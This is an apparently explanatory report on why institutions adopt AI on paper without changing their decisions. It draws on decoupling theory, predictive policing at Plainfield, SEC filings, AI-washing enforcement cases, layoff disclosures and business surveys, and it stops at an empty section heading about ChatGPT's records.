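# Why institutions adopt AI on paper while their decisions stay unchanged

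## What counts as adopting AI, and how a gap between claim and practice is measured

Institutions adopt AI on paper when they announce, buy, register or mandate an AI system. Their staff may then check every relevant decision against the system, or they may go on deciding as they did before. Sociologists described the same gap between formal adoption and practice in schools and hospitals in the 1970s, and in the 1990s information systems researchers measured it for software that firms bought but hardly used. Concepts from both literatures apply to AI with little change.

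In 2018 the police department of Plainfield, New Jersey, was a customer of PredPol, a company (later Geolitica) whose software predicted where and during which shift crimes such as robbery and car theft would happen. The department received 80 predictions a day. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) uses the log of officers' visits to the predicted places, which held 212 entries of about 20 minutes each, or some 70 hours of patrol. Another 23,631 predictions had no logged visit. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), and the department eventually got rid of the software. *Plainfield Police Department*, an entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, a public register of police technology, lists the department as a user of predictive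 policing from 24 February 2018 to 1 January 2019. Such registers can be used to build a deployment count, a tally of AI systems announced, cleared, bought or registered that is taken as a measure of how much AI is in use. A count built this way will give Plainfield the same weight as a department that sends a car to every predicted spot.

### From announcement to outcome

People use "adoption" to mean almost anything from announcing an AI tool to changing outcomes with it. Yu, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, split it into parts. Organisational adoption is an organisation's choice to procure and deploy an AI tool. Decision-maker adoption is an individual's voluntary choice to consult the tool consistently. Reliance is the rate at which decision-makers replace their initial judgement with the tool's output, which presupposes that they consult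 it. Most research on how people work with AI starts from reliance. Experimenters give participants a tool and measure how far they defer to it, so these studies miss people such as doctors who never open the tool.

A finer division helps when the question is where an adoption stalls. Suppose a bank says that AI supports its lending.

| Step | What has happened at the bank | How things can stop there |
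|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The annual report states that AI supports lending | No contract follows |
| Purchase | The bank signs for a credit-scoring tool | Nobody connects it to the loan system |
| Access | Loan officers can open the score on their screens | They decide without opening it |
| Consultation | An officer reads the score before deciding | She keeps her own first judgement every time |
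| Reliance | She drops her first judgement and takes the tool's | A credit committee reverses her |
| Changed decision | The bank lends to someone it would have refused | Defaults and profits stay where they were |
| Changed outcome | Fewer borrowers default | |

Organisational adoption covers purchase and access. Decision-maker adoption is habitual consultation. Yu and colleagues require this consultation to be voluntary, so officers who open the score because a rule forces them to are consulting it but have not adopted it by their definition.

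Consultation and reliance are harder to tell apart from outside than the table suggests. If the officer already meant to approve the loan and the tool recommends approval, the file shows a decision that matches the recommendation, even though she didn't rely on it. If she refuses the loan against the recommendation, the file shows the same override whether she weighed the score and rejected it or never read it. Agreement and override rates, which are often the only figures available, are therefore of little use for measuring the tool's influence unless someone also knows what the officer would have decided alone.

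The sequence can also start in the middle, when staff paste case notes into private accounts with a chatbot their employer never announced or bought. Any count that begins with purchases misses this use, often called shadow AI.

### Decoupling and the assimilation gap

Organisational sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice decoupling. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), whose *Institutionalized Organizations* distinguished an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day work. Formal structure is the blueprint of offices, departments, positions and programmes, together with the goals and policies that link them. Studies kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out, and Meyer and Rowan took this as evidence against most theorists' assumption that organisations run more or less as the blueprint lays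 down. In their account, an organisation keeps up the structures that outsiders expect of it while its staff do the work as circumstances require. A university, for example, maintains certain departments whatever their enrolment. "Schools produce students, not learning," they wrote. This does not require anyone to lie, and they described the confidence that people inside and outside place in such an organisation as "in no way fraudulent".

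Their evidence came mainly from qualitative work on schools. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, quantified the idea using share buybacks. A buyback programme is a board-approved plan to purchase a stated number of the company's own shares and so return spare cash to shareholders. The plan sets no purchase dates, and a firm can announce one and buy nothing. Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American firms, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after adoption, they divided the shares a firm bought by the shares it could still buy under the plan that year. The average was 9%. At that pace, a firm would have left more than half of the shares unbought after five years. Their earlier work examined executive incentive plans, which firms adopted to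 tie managers' pay to the share price, and found that in 54% of cases the firm never granted any shares.

In *Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry accepted that some companies announce buybacks they never mean to carry out, but said these are rare and that most buybacks have sound economic motives. This is compatible with Westphal and Zajac's position, because they measured how much firms bought and concede that a lawsuit or a price war will sometimes have used up the money. A low figure therefore shows that a firm bought less than it announced, but not whether it meant to follow through. The same limit applies when an institution claims to have adopted AI.

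In the buyback case, the policy exists but nobody carries it out, or not fully. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They distinguish it from means–ends decoupling, in which people carry out the policy but it does not produce the intended result. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential because outside pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what they say, even where nobody can tell whether it works. The consequences they list are increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from core goals. Research on corporate responsibility has also shifted its attention to results. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to study how companies' programmes affect the environment and society,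 as well as whether companies implement them.

Plainfield is a case of policy–practice decoupling, because officers seldom went to the predicted places. If they had, it would probably have become a case of means–ends decoupling. The Markup found that only 0.1% of the burglary predictions came true. The analysis left out places that officers had visited, so deterrence by patrols cannot explain the low rate. Policy–practice decoupling stops the sequence in the bank table somewhere between announcement and consultation, and means–ends decoupling stops it later, so they need different remedies. More training or a stricter mandate might have sent Plainfield's officers to the predicted places, but it would not have made the predictions more accurate.

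A gap may also be a delay. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) observes that firms may acquire an information technology widely but deploy it only sparsely. For each technology, it plots the cumulative number of firms that had acquired it by a given date and the cumulative number that had deployed it. The distance between the two curves is the assimilation gap. The gap was significant for relational databases, "fourth-generation" programming languages, and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which automate parts of designing and writing programs. It was very pronounced for CASE tools. The paper warns against concluding from sales data that a technology is bound to become widely used.

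Kemerer's *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (1992) collects figures on how little organisations used computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. In one study, a year after introduction, 70% of the tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity. Another organisation did not use 80 to 90% of the packages it had bought.

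An assimilation gap closes if deployment catches up, whereas decoupling by definition lasts. The two look identical at a single date, because a firm with licences and no users may be six months from heavy use or may never get there. Telling them apart takes at least two measurements, far enough apart for a slow organisation to have acted. Westphal and Zajac gave the firms they studied five years and got substantially the same results with windows of two or three.

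### Four ways to measure the gap

Westphal and Zajac's method is the most direct, comparing what an organisation said it would do with records of what it did. It worked for buybacks because the promises included a number and a commercial database tracked the purchases, which they checked against the financial press. Few statements about AI include a number. "AI supports our lending" gives no quantity to compare with a record, so the researcher has to decide what would count as keeping the promise, and much of the result depends on that decision. Records also miss informal use. A contract and an invoice show that a bank bought a tool, but their absence does not show that its officers work without AI.

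Surveys are cheap and cover many organisations at once, but their results depend heavily on which step of adoption the question covers. *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026) reports a survey of internal audit teams, which check their own company's controls. In that survey, 93% of teams used AI, 15% had structured use cases, and 54% of the executives in charge did not measure its value. A headline could fairly give either 93% or 15% as the adoption rate. Respondents also have reasons to distort their answers. Kemerer warned that developers may misreport their output to look productive, and that staff book hours to the wrong project when the right one is over budget. In one survey he cites, more than a third of users of one class of CASE tools claimed full proficiency within one or two months. Two industry forecasts estimated that such tools would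 take about six months, or more than a year, just to stop slowing people down. Proficiency and productivity are different, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about self-assessment.

Usage logs avoid the flattering answers people may give about their own behavior, and they can provide evidence that people consulted a tool, which purchase records cannot. But logs can miss use or record it where there was none. Plainfield's 212 entries came from dispatchers, who noted where officers were when they radioed in. Officers who visited a predicted corner without radioing in were not recorded, while some who were there on other business may have been. Similarly, a software log may show that a window was open, but not that anyone read it. Logs also can't show whether users relied on a tool, because they don't record what users would have decided without it.

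Often there is no log to examine. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) covered 38 law enforcement agencies, and only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted zones. This roughly fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that decoupled organisations keep inspection to a minimum and let data on technical performance disappear from view. The institutions with the widest gaps between claim and practice may therefore have the least data to show a researcher, so an average across institutions that do keep logs will probably overstate use.

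**Decisions with and without the tool.** Only a comparison of this kind can establish that a tool changed anything. The best version assigns access at random, by case or by decision-maker. Others compare decisions before and after introduction, or ask people for a judgement, show them the output and ask again. What such a study finds depends on which step it manipulates, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let *c* be the share of decisions in which the decision-maker consults the tool, and *r* the share of those consultations that change the decision. If the tool has no influence on people who do not look at it, the share of all decisions that it changes is

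*c* × *r*.

If loan officers open the score in 5% of cases and change their minds in 20% of those, the tool changes 1% of decisions. A laboratory experiment that shows every participant the score would estimate *r*, the 20%. A field trial that gives a random half of the officers access would estimate the overall 1%, if it can detect an effect that small. If about half of applicants were approved before and all the changes go in one direction, a trial would need about 39,000 decisions in each group to reliably detect a one-point shift, but only about 100 to detect a twenty-point shift. A field trial that finds no effect may therefore mean that officers read the score and ignored it, that they never opened it, or that the trial was too small. Usage logs would distinguish the first two.

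Timing and selection can distort the comparison as well. The first projects with a new tool often go worse than projects without it. Kemerer quotes a forecast that productivity with CASE tools would fall by half for six months, match the old methods for the next six, and then be 30 to 50% higher. If that forecast were right, the same tool would look harmful in a study at month three and helpful in one at month eighteen. Pilot projects also attract volunteers who like new technology, and people tend to work harder when they know someone is measuring them (the Hawthorne effect). A tool that did well among eager, well-trained staff at one site may meet hostility at the next, where management has imposed it.

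Totals can also hide changes. If the score leads officers to approve fifty applicants they would have refused and to refuse fifty they would have approved, the approval rate stays the same even though a hundred people got a different answer. A study has to follow individual cases, or at least kinds of cases, to detect this. It also needs another measure, such as defaults among the borrowers, to show whether the new answers were better.

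## What companies tell investors about AI

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. In the bank example, these reports correspond to the announcement step, and each one is dated. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI at least once in their annual report, known as Form 10-K, rose from 12.97% in 2020 to 50.60% in 2024. Among reports that mentioned AI, the average number of AI sentences rose from 4.96 to 9.27. Such counts give the same weight to a fraud model that checks every payment and a warning that competitors may be better at AI.

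### How much of the text describes AI in use

Karasan (2026) separated the two in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*. He collected 33,064 filings from companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms, at any point between January 2017 and December 2025. The filings include annual reports, quarterly reports and the shorter notices that companies file on events such as earnings. He searched about 22.9 million sentences for keywords and found 26,279 AI passages, each made up of the matching sentence and the sentences next to it.

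A passage counts as operational if it names the company or one of its units as the actor, identifies an AI technology and an application, and explicitly states that the technology is in use or already implemented. For example, a passage reporting that a firm uses machine learning to route customer requests qualifies, but one about plans to build such a system does not.

Karasan had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classify every passage three times, and accepted the operational label when at least two of the runs agreed and pointed to overlapping text. He had decided in advance to use these labels uncorrected only if at least 85% of the passages that the model called operational really were. The figure came out at 80.6%, and the model missed almost half of the truly operational passages. So he corrected its count with 1,000 passages labelled by hand:

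*p* = (1/*N*) × [Σ*Ŷ* + Σ(*Y* − *Ŷ*)/*π*]

*N* is the number of passages, *Ŷ* is 1 if the model called a passage operational and 0 if not, and *Y* is the human label, coded the same way. The first sum runs over all passages and the second over the audited ones. *π* is the chance that the audit would pick a given passage, so one with a one-in-sixty chance represents sixty. *π* is 1 for the first 200 audited passages, which represent only themselves. The model labelled 3,049 passages operational. The audit removed an estimated 590 of them and added 1,886 that the model had missed, for a total of 4,345, or 16.53% of all AI passages.

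| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 |
| Operational passages per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 |
| Share operational | 25.76% | 13.45% |
| Share describing plans | 7.04% | 5.97% |
| Share describing pilots | 0.84% | 0.00% |
| Share general or uncertain | 66.36% | 80.58% |

The number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, while the number describing AI in use rose 3.3-fold, so about 89% of the net increase was about something else. Most of the new text fell into the general or uncertain group, which includes risk warnings, market commentary and AI that customers or competitors use. The share of passages about plans and pilots did not grow.

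The operational share roughly halved, but the number of operational passages per filing more than tripled. This is what Karasan calls dilution, in which companies write more about AI in use but their other talk about AI grows faster. Under displacement, the alternative, companies would have written less about AI in use than before because other talk about AI had taken its place. The number of operational passages per filing is the number of AI passages per filing multiplied by the operational share. By Karasan's decomposition, the growth in AI talk would by itself have added 30.60 operational passages per 100 filings, but the falling share reduced that gain by 13.21.

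The operational share of AI passages fell mostly in 2023, when AI passages rose from 44.29 to 71.24 per 100 filings while operational ones stayed flat. Operational passages then climbed to 25.25 in 2024 and 39.26 in 2025, but their share has stayed between 12% and 14% since 2023. Karasan likens the difference between the two to an assimilation gap. If reports of use were closing that gap, the share would be rising towards its old level, but it had hardly moved by 2025.

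The share fell by 13.39 percentage points within the same sector and type of filing, so a change in the mix of documents does not explain the drop. Leaving out terms specific to generative AI made almost no difference. In annual reports alone, the share fell by 11.29 points. AI passages in the average annual report rose from about 1.2 to 8.4, while operational passages rose from about 0.3 to 1.3.

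None of this is evidence that companies use AI. A company can report AI it doesn't run or omit systems it does, and several passages may describe one system. The operational label also covers AI in the products a company sells. It would apply to a software firm's passage about its AI search feature, even though that passage would not show how the firm makes its own decisions.

Karasan argues that symbolic adoption in place of real adoption would appear as displacement, so he treats his result as different from decoupling. That inference is weak, because a company that falsely reports AI in operation adds to the operational count. A mixture of real use and false claims would also look like dilution.

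The labels also have weaknesses. After a human annotator labelled the first 200 passages, an AI-assisted review changed 126 values across 68 of them. Karasan's records do not show whether AI also helped correct the other 800. He has no measure of how often two independent annotators would agree, and his margins of error account for sampling but not for mislabelling. When he substituted an alternative set of corrected labels for 300 passages, the overall share moved only from 16.53% to 15.73%. Mislabelling that affected both periods equally would shift the share in both, but could hardly halve it from one period to the next.

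### Statements compared with hiring, investment and productivity

Westphal and Zajac could compare announced buybacks with actual purchases. For AI, the closest equivalents to purchase data are records of AI hiring and investment. Karasan cites two studies that use such records, Li (2025) and Liu, Ran and Wang (2026), and both find that firms' statements about AI diverge from their actions. These measures are imperfect because a company can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring AI engineers, and one that spends heavily may end up with tools its staff ignore.

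*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article by Mark Ma in Fortune, describes a five-year study of American public companies. Ma and his colleagues combined millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor with thousands of financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Some companies cut staff first to free money for AI. The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, though the share price of the payments company Block jumped.

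Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity, but companies whose employees viewed AI more favourably were more productive. Reviews that mentioned AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Ma concludes that layoffs make the remaining staff fear for their jobs, which undermines the gains that AI was supposed to bring.

The causation could also be reversed, since employees of a struggling company may be unhappy with everything, including its AI. Either way, investors would have learned more about whether AI was paying off from employees than from managers.

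### When the claim is false

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The term comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had told the public from 2019 to 2023 that it used clients' data to train AI that could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". Delphia occasionally collected some client data but never used it as an input to its investing algorithms, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Delphia admitted to SEC staff in a 2021 examination, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that it had not used the data and had not developed an algorithm to do so, but it kept making the claims for about two more years.

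The SEC censured Delphia, ordered it to stop and imposed a $225,000 penalty. The other adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, and it paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

Presto Voice, a product from the restaurant technology company Presto Automation, did use AI to help take drive-through orders. In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company's own version used speech recognition to turn the customer's words into text. Off-site workers, often in the Philippines or India, read the text on a screen and entered every order, and the system then read a confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version,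 which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed workers for about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that Presto Voice had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that someone in Manila typed counted as one without intervention. In January 2023 an executive complained that the company was quoting the figure while "AI is doing NONE of the work".

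Presto also did not tell investors that until September 2022 every unit in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, and instead described the technology as its own. It disclosed the facts in late 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, taking into account its finances, corrections and cooperation.

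Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for his shopping app Nate, allegedly told investors that AI completed purchases on any retail website "without human intervention". In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but the system never completed purchases consistently. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret.

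The two criminal counts carry up to 20 years in prison each. Saniger pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case about AI disclosure to head for trial instead of a settlement. Another founder, the former chief executive of Kubient, has already gone to prison. Kubient sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud, and he pleaded guilty after the company advertised results for which it had analysed no actual data. He was sentenced to a year and a day.

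Cases have continued in 2026, including a settled action the SEC filed in August over a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people for an online marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable, and its waiting list of customers did not exist. The founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and hand over another $50,000 plus interest.

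In May the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, acted against three companies over an AI tool called "Active Listening". It was the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), and seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses. An institution can therefore adopt AI on paper in good faith if its supplier misdescribed the product. A count of AI deployments would include every restaurant that installed Presto Voice.

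### Why true but empty statements escape

The SEC applied Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act to Presto. That section forbids obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, or through the omission of a material fact that makes other statements misleading. The SEC does not have to prove intent, since negligence is enough.

The second part of the rule covers some statements that are accurate in a narrow sense. Presto's non-intervention rate measured the share of orders in which restaurant staff did not intervene. The SEC found the rate misleading because investors would take it to mean that humans were hardly involved.

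A bank takes less legal risk by writing "AI supports our lending," because the sentence is true even if only a few officers open the credit score now and then. The bank hasn't said how many loans the score affects, so an investor may believe that AI drives the lending. One could argue that the bank has left out the fact that matters, but it is unclear whether it would be liable for the omission. Quinn Emanuel points out that companies have settled the earlier cases without admitting or denying the findings, so the outer limits of liability remain ill-defined.

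In each of the SEC and criminal cases above, the company was raising money or winning clients by claiming a capability or business prospects it did not have. None of the cases involved a company that bought a working tool which its staff then ignored. A regulator would have much less basis for a case against an ordinary bank or insurer with policy–practice decoupling, because the contract, the software and the training sessions are all real.

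Enforcement may even encourage vagueness. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics. Companies can follow that advice by checking their numbers or, more easily, by leaving them out. If many leave them out, cases like Presto's would lead to more of the general passages that Karasan counted, although he did not test for motives.

The SEC's enforcement chief says the agency's attorneys are looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* (2026). Investors are also suing more often, with seven AI-related class actions filed in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

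### What employers tick on a layoff notice

Layoffs allow a comparison between what companies announce and what they put on an official form. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts. In November, consumer goods makers and insurers cited AI, as did technology companies.

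Under New York State's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers give the state advance notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked the box. They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or relocation. Giella (December 2026) also reported no notices that cited AI.

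Chance alone is unlikely to explain why none of the 160 notices had the AI box ticked. If AI had contributed to one in twenty of the layoffs and employers answered accurately, the probability of that result would be about 1 in 3,700. Even at one in fifty, it would be about 4%. The New York figure is not directly comparable with Challenger's 21%, though. His firm counts jobs nationwide, and a few very large cuts at technology companies could account for much of the total, whereas the New York figure counts companies in one state over a different period.

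The form may explain part of the gap. New York added the question without amending the statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The form doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", and employers may wonder whether the question covers any contribution by AI or only cases where AI was the main cause. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether it is mandatory. Employers may also prefer to play down AI's role when reporting to a regulator.

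Alternatively, the notices may be closer to the truth. A company that cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. The totals cannot show which account is wrong, or whether the same companies gave both. Finding out would require matching each company's notice with its public explanation for the same layoff.

Other states are starting to require disclosure of AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut's rules on reporting whether layoffs are connected to AI took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law in September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, but it leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly totals. In August, supporters of a broader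 New York bill were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The bill would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices, whether or not they are laying anyone off.

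## Company surveys and usage records

In 2025, 20% of European Union firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. McKinsey's survey of organisations in 2025 found that 88% used AI. In its next survey, nearly nine in ten respondents again reported regular use (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

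The Eurostat and McKinsey figures can both be right because they count different things. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, counts firms, so a bakery with twelve staff counts as much as a carmaker. McKinsey counts the people who answered its questionnaire, and many of them work for very large companies. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue said AI was scaling across the enterprise, against a third of those at smaller ones and 44% overall. For these percentages to be consistent, about half of the respondents must have come from the larger organisations.

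The same facts can produce different adoption rates, depending on how a survey counts firms. Suppose 14 of 90 firms with 10 employees each use AI, as do 6 of 10 firms with 500 employees each. Twenty of the 100 firms use AI, but they employ 53% of the workers. A survey that weights each firm by its staff would report 53% adoption rather than 20%.

Firm size explains only part of the gap. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, found in June 2026 that 49% of firms with 250 or more employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. Even the figure for large firms is far below nine in ten. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from what the surveys ask and who answers them. McKinsey asks about regular use in at least one business function, so a firm counts if one marketing team regularly uses a chatbot. People who agree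 to fill in a questionnaire on AI are also more likely than most to know about that team. The ONS suggests that lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular functions, while higher ones tend to capture senior managers' views of whether the firm uses any AI.

Researchers surveyed British businesses about their use of AI at least six times in about a year. Two of the surveys are official, one by the ONS and one by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The department's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) rests on 3,503 telephone interviews, and Ingham (2026) reports its results in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives. Technology sellers took part in two more. One was by Intuit, which makes the accounting software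 QuickBooks, and is covered in Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). The other was by the British Chambers of Commerce and Atos, an IT services company, and is covered in IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The sixth, covered in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*, went to 1,320 micro and small businesses.

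| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro and small businesses | 2026 | Regular use | 21% |
| Businesses, by telephone (government survey) | January to April 2026 | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| Firms with 10 or more employees (official statistics) | June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Firms, about 94% of them small or mid-sized (Chambers of Commerce and Atos) | Published March 2026 | Active use | 54% |
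| Senior executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | At least one AI technology | 71% |
| Small businesses (Intuit) | Published November 2026 | Regular use | 88% |

The top and bottom rows are the hardest to reconcile. Both concern regular use by small businesses, yet they are 67 points apart. Growth during the year could explain some of the gap, but Intuit's figure for October 2025 was already 68%. The remaining explanations are differences in the samples or in what respondents took "AI" to mean. If Intuit reached mainly firms that already keep their books in software, it would find far more AI use than a survey that also reached firms with paper records. Intuit also benefits commercially if small firms believe that everyone else has adopted AI.

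Two of the British surveys found that far fewer firms use AI deeply than use it at all. Among AI-using firms with ten or more employees, only 10% told the ONS that they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms of that size. That figure may change, because the ONS first asked about the extent of use in June 2026 and large firms were often unsure of the answer. The share of firms using AI almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026, from 12% to 35%, but the average number of AI technologies used by those firms rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. In the survey that SME Web covers, 6% of small businesses had built AI into daily work across the business. By contrast, 44% of the respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues said that AI was scaling across their enterprise. Company size alone does not explain the difference, since only 9% of AI-using firms with 250 or more employees told the ONS that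 they used it extensively. However, an organisation can be scaling AI while most of its work is still done without it.

### What executives think AI has changed

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They worked with central banks to get a high response rate from people who ignore most questionnaires. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use it. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

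That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The figure covers only the executives' own use, and their staff may use AI far more or far less. It still matters because many of a firm's larger decisions pass through these people, most of whom were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers.

More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity (sales per employee). Sales per employee change with prices, orders and staffing, so an executive would not notice a gain of half a per cent from AI. Many firms had also used AI for only part of the three years. The answers are good evidence against large effects at most firms, but weak evidence against small ones.

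The same executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, effects large enough to show up in national growth figures. Nearly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people, since growth in output per worker is roughly output growth minus employment growth (0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, close to the predicted 1.4). American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Most of the gains executives predicted would have to come from firms that already use AI and have seen little from it, since 69% use it now and 75% expect to within three years.

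Forecasts of this kind have a short and poor record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in the 2026 survey, only about half that share said their workforce had shrunk because of AI. Even so, 39% now expect a decline in the coming year.

Half of the AI-using firms in the British government's survey reported higher productivity overall and described the increase as modest, according to Ingham. On costs, 24% reported savings, 9% reported increases and 64% had seen no immediate financial effect. Administration was the most common use. Only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

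These answers come from a group that is changing quickly. The first survey in the series, which Technopolis Group carried out with IFF Research between February and May 2025, put adoption at 16%, half the 2026 figure. At least half of the firms using AI in early 2026 had therefore probably not been using it a year before. Because new users pull down the average, the share of users who report gains can fall from one year to the next even if every firm that already used AI is doing better. A falling share would not by itself mean that AI had disappointed anyone. Separating the effect of new users from disappointment would require following the same firms over time, as measuring an assimilation gap does.

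In the McKinsey survey reported by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI. The 37% figure was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations scaling AI across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its impact significant.

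Half of the respondents also said that AI helped them make better decisions. Few surveys ask about decisions at all, but a manager could truthfully say this after using a chatbot to check a choice she had already made. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because staff could build it with AI coding tools. This answer is more informative because it describes something the organisation would not otherwise have done, although the decision concerned software and not its customers.

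AI can save employees time without improving their company's financial results. Someone who finishes a report in three hours instead of four may write a second report, polish the first or go home early, none of which increases the firm's sales. McKinsey's explanation is that most organisations add AI to existing work without redesigning it. People may also overestimate the time they save. Surveys cannot settle this, because the same people report both their use of AI and its benefits.

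### Danish pay records

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided part of this problem by using government records to measure the outcome. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be useful, including software development, accounting, teaching and journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to records of each worker's pay and hours. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who did not, and between workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots and those where they did not.

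"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a study of Danish workers, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations it covered. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour of the 37-hour Danish week, but little of that saving turned into higher pay.

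Pay and hours are only two of the places where an effect could appear. These records would miss an accountant who handles more clients in the same week for the same salary, or one who gives better advice. The surveys also ended in 2024, before most workplaces had AI agents that could carry out a task from start to finish. The study is therefore strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots at work but weak evidence about 2026. It is most useful here as a lesson in method, because workers' reports of saved time did not match the official records of their pay.

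### What ChatGPT's records show

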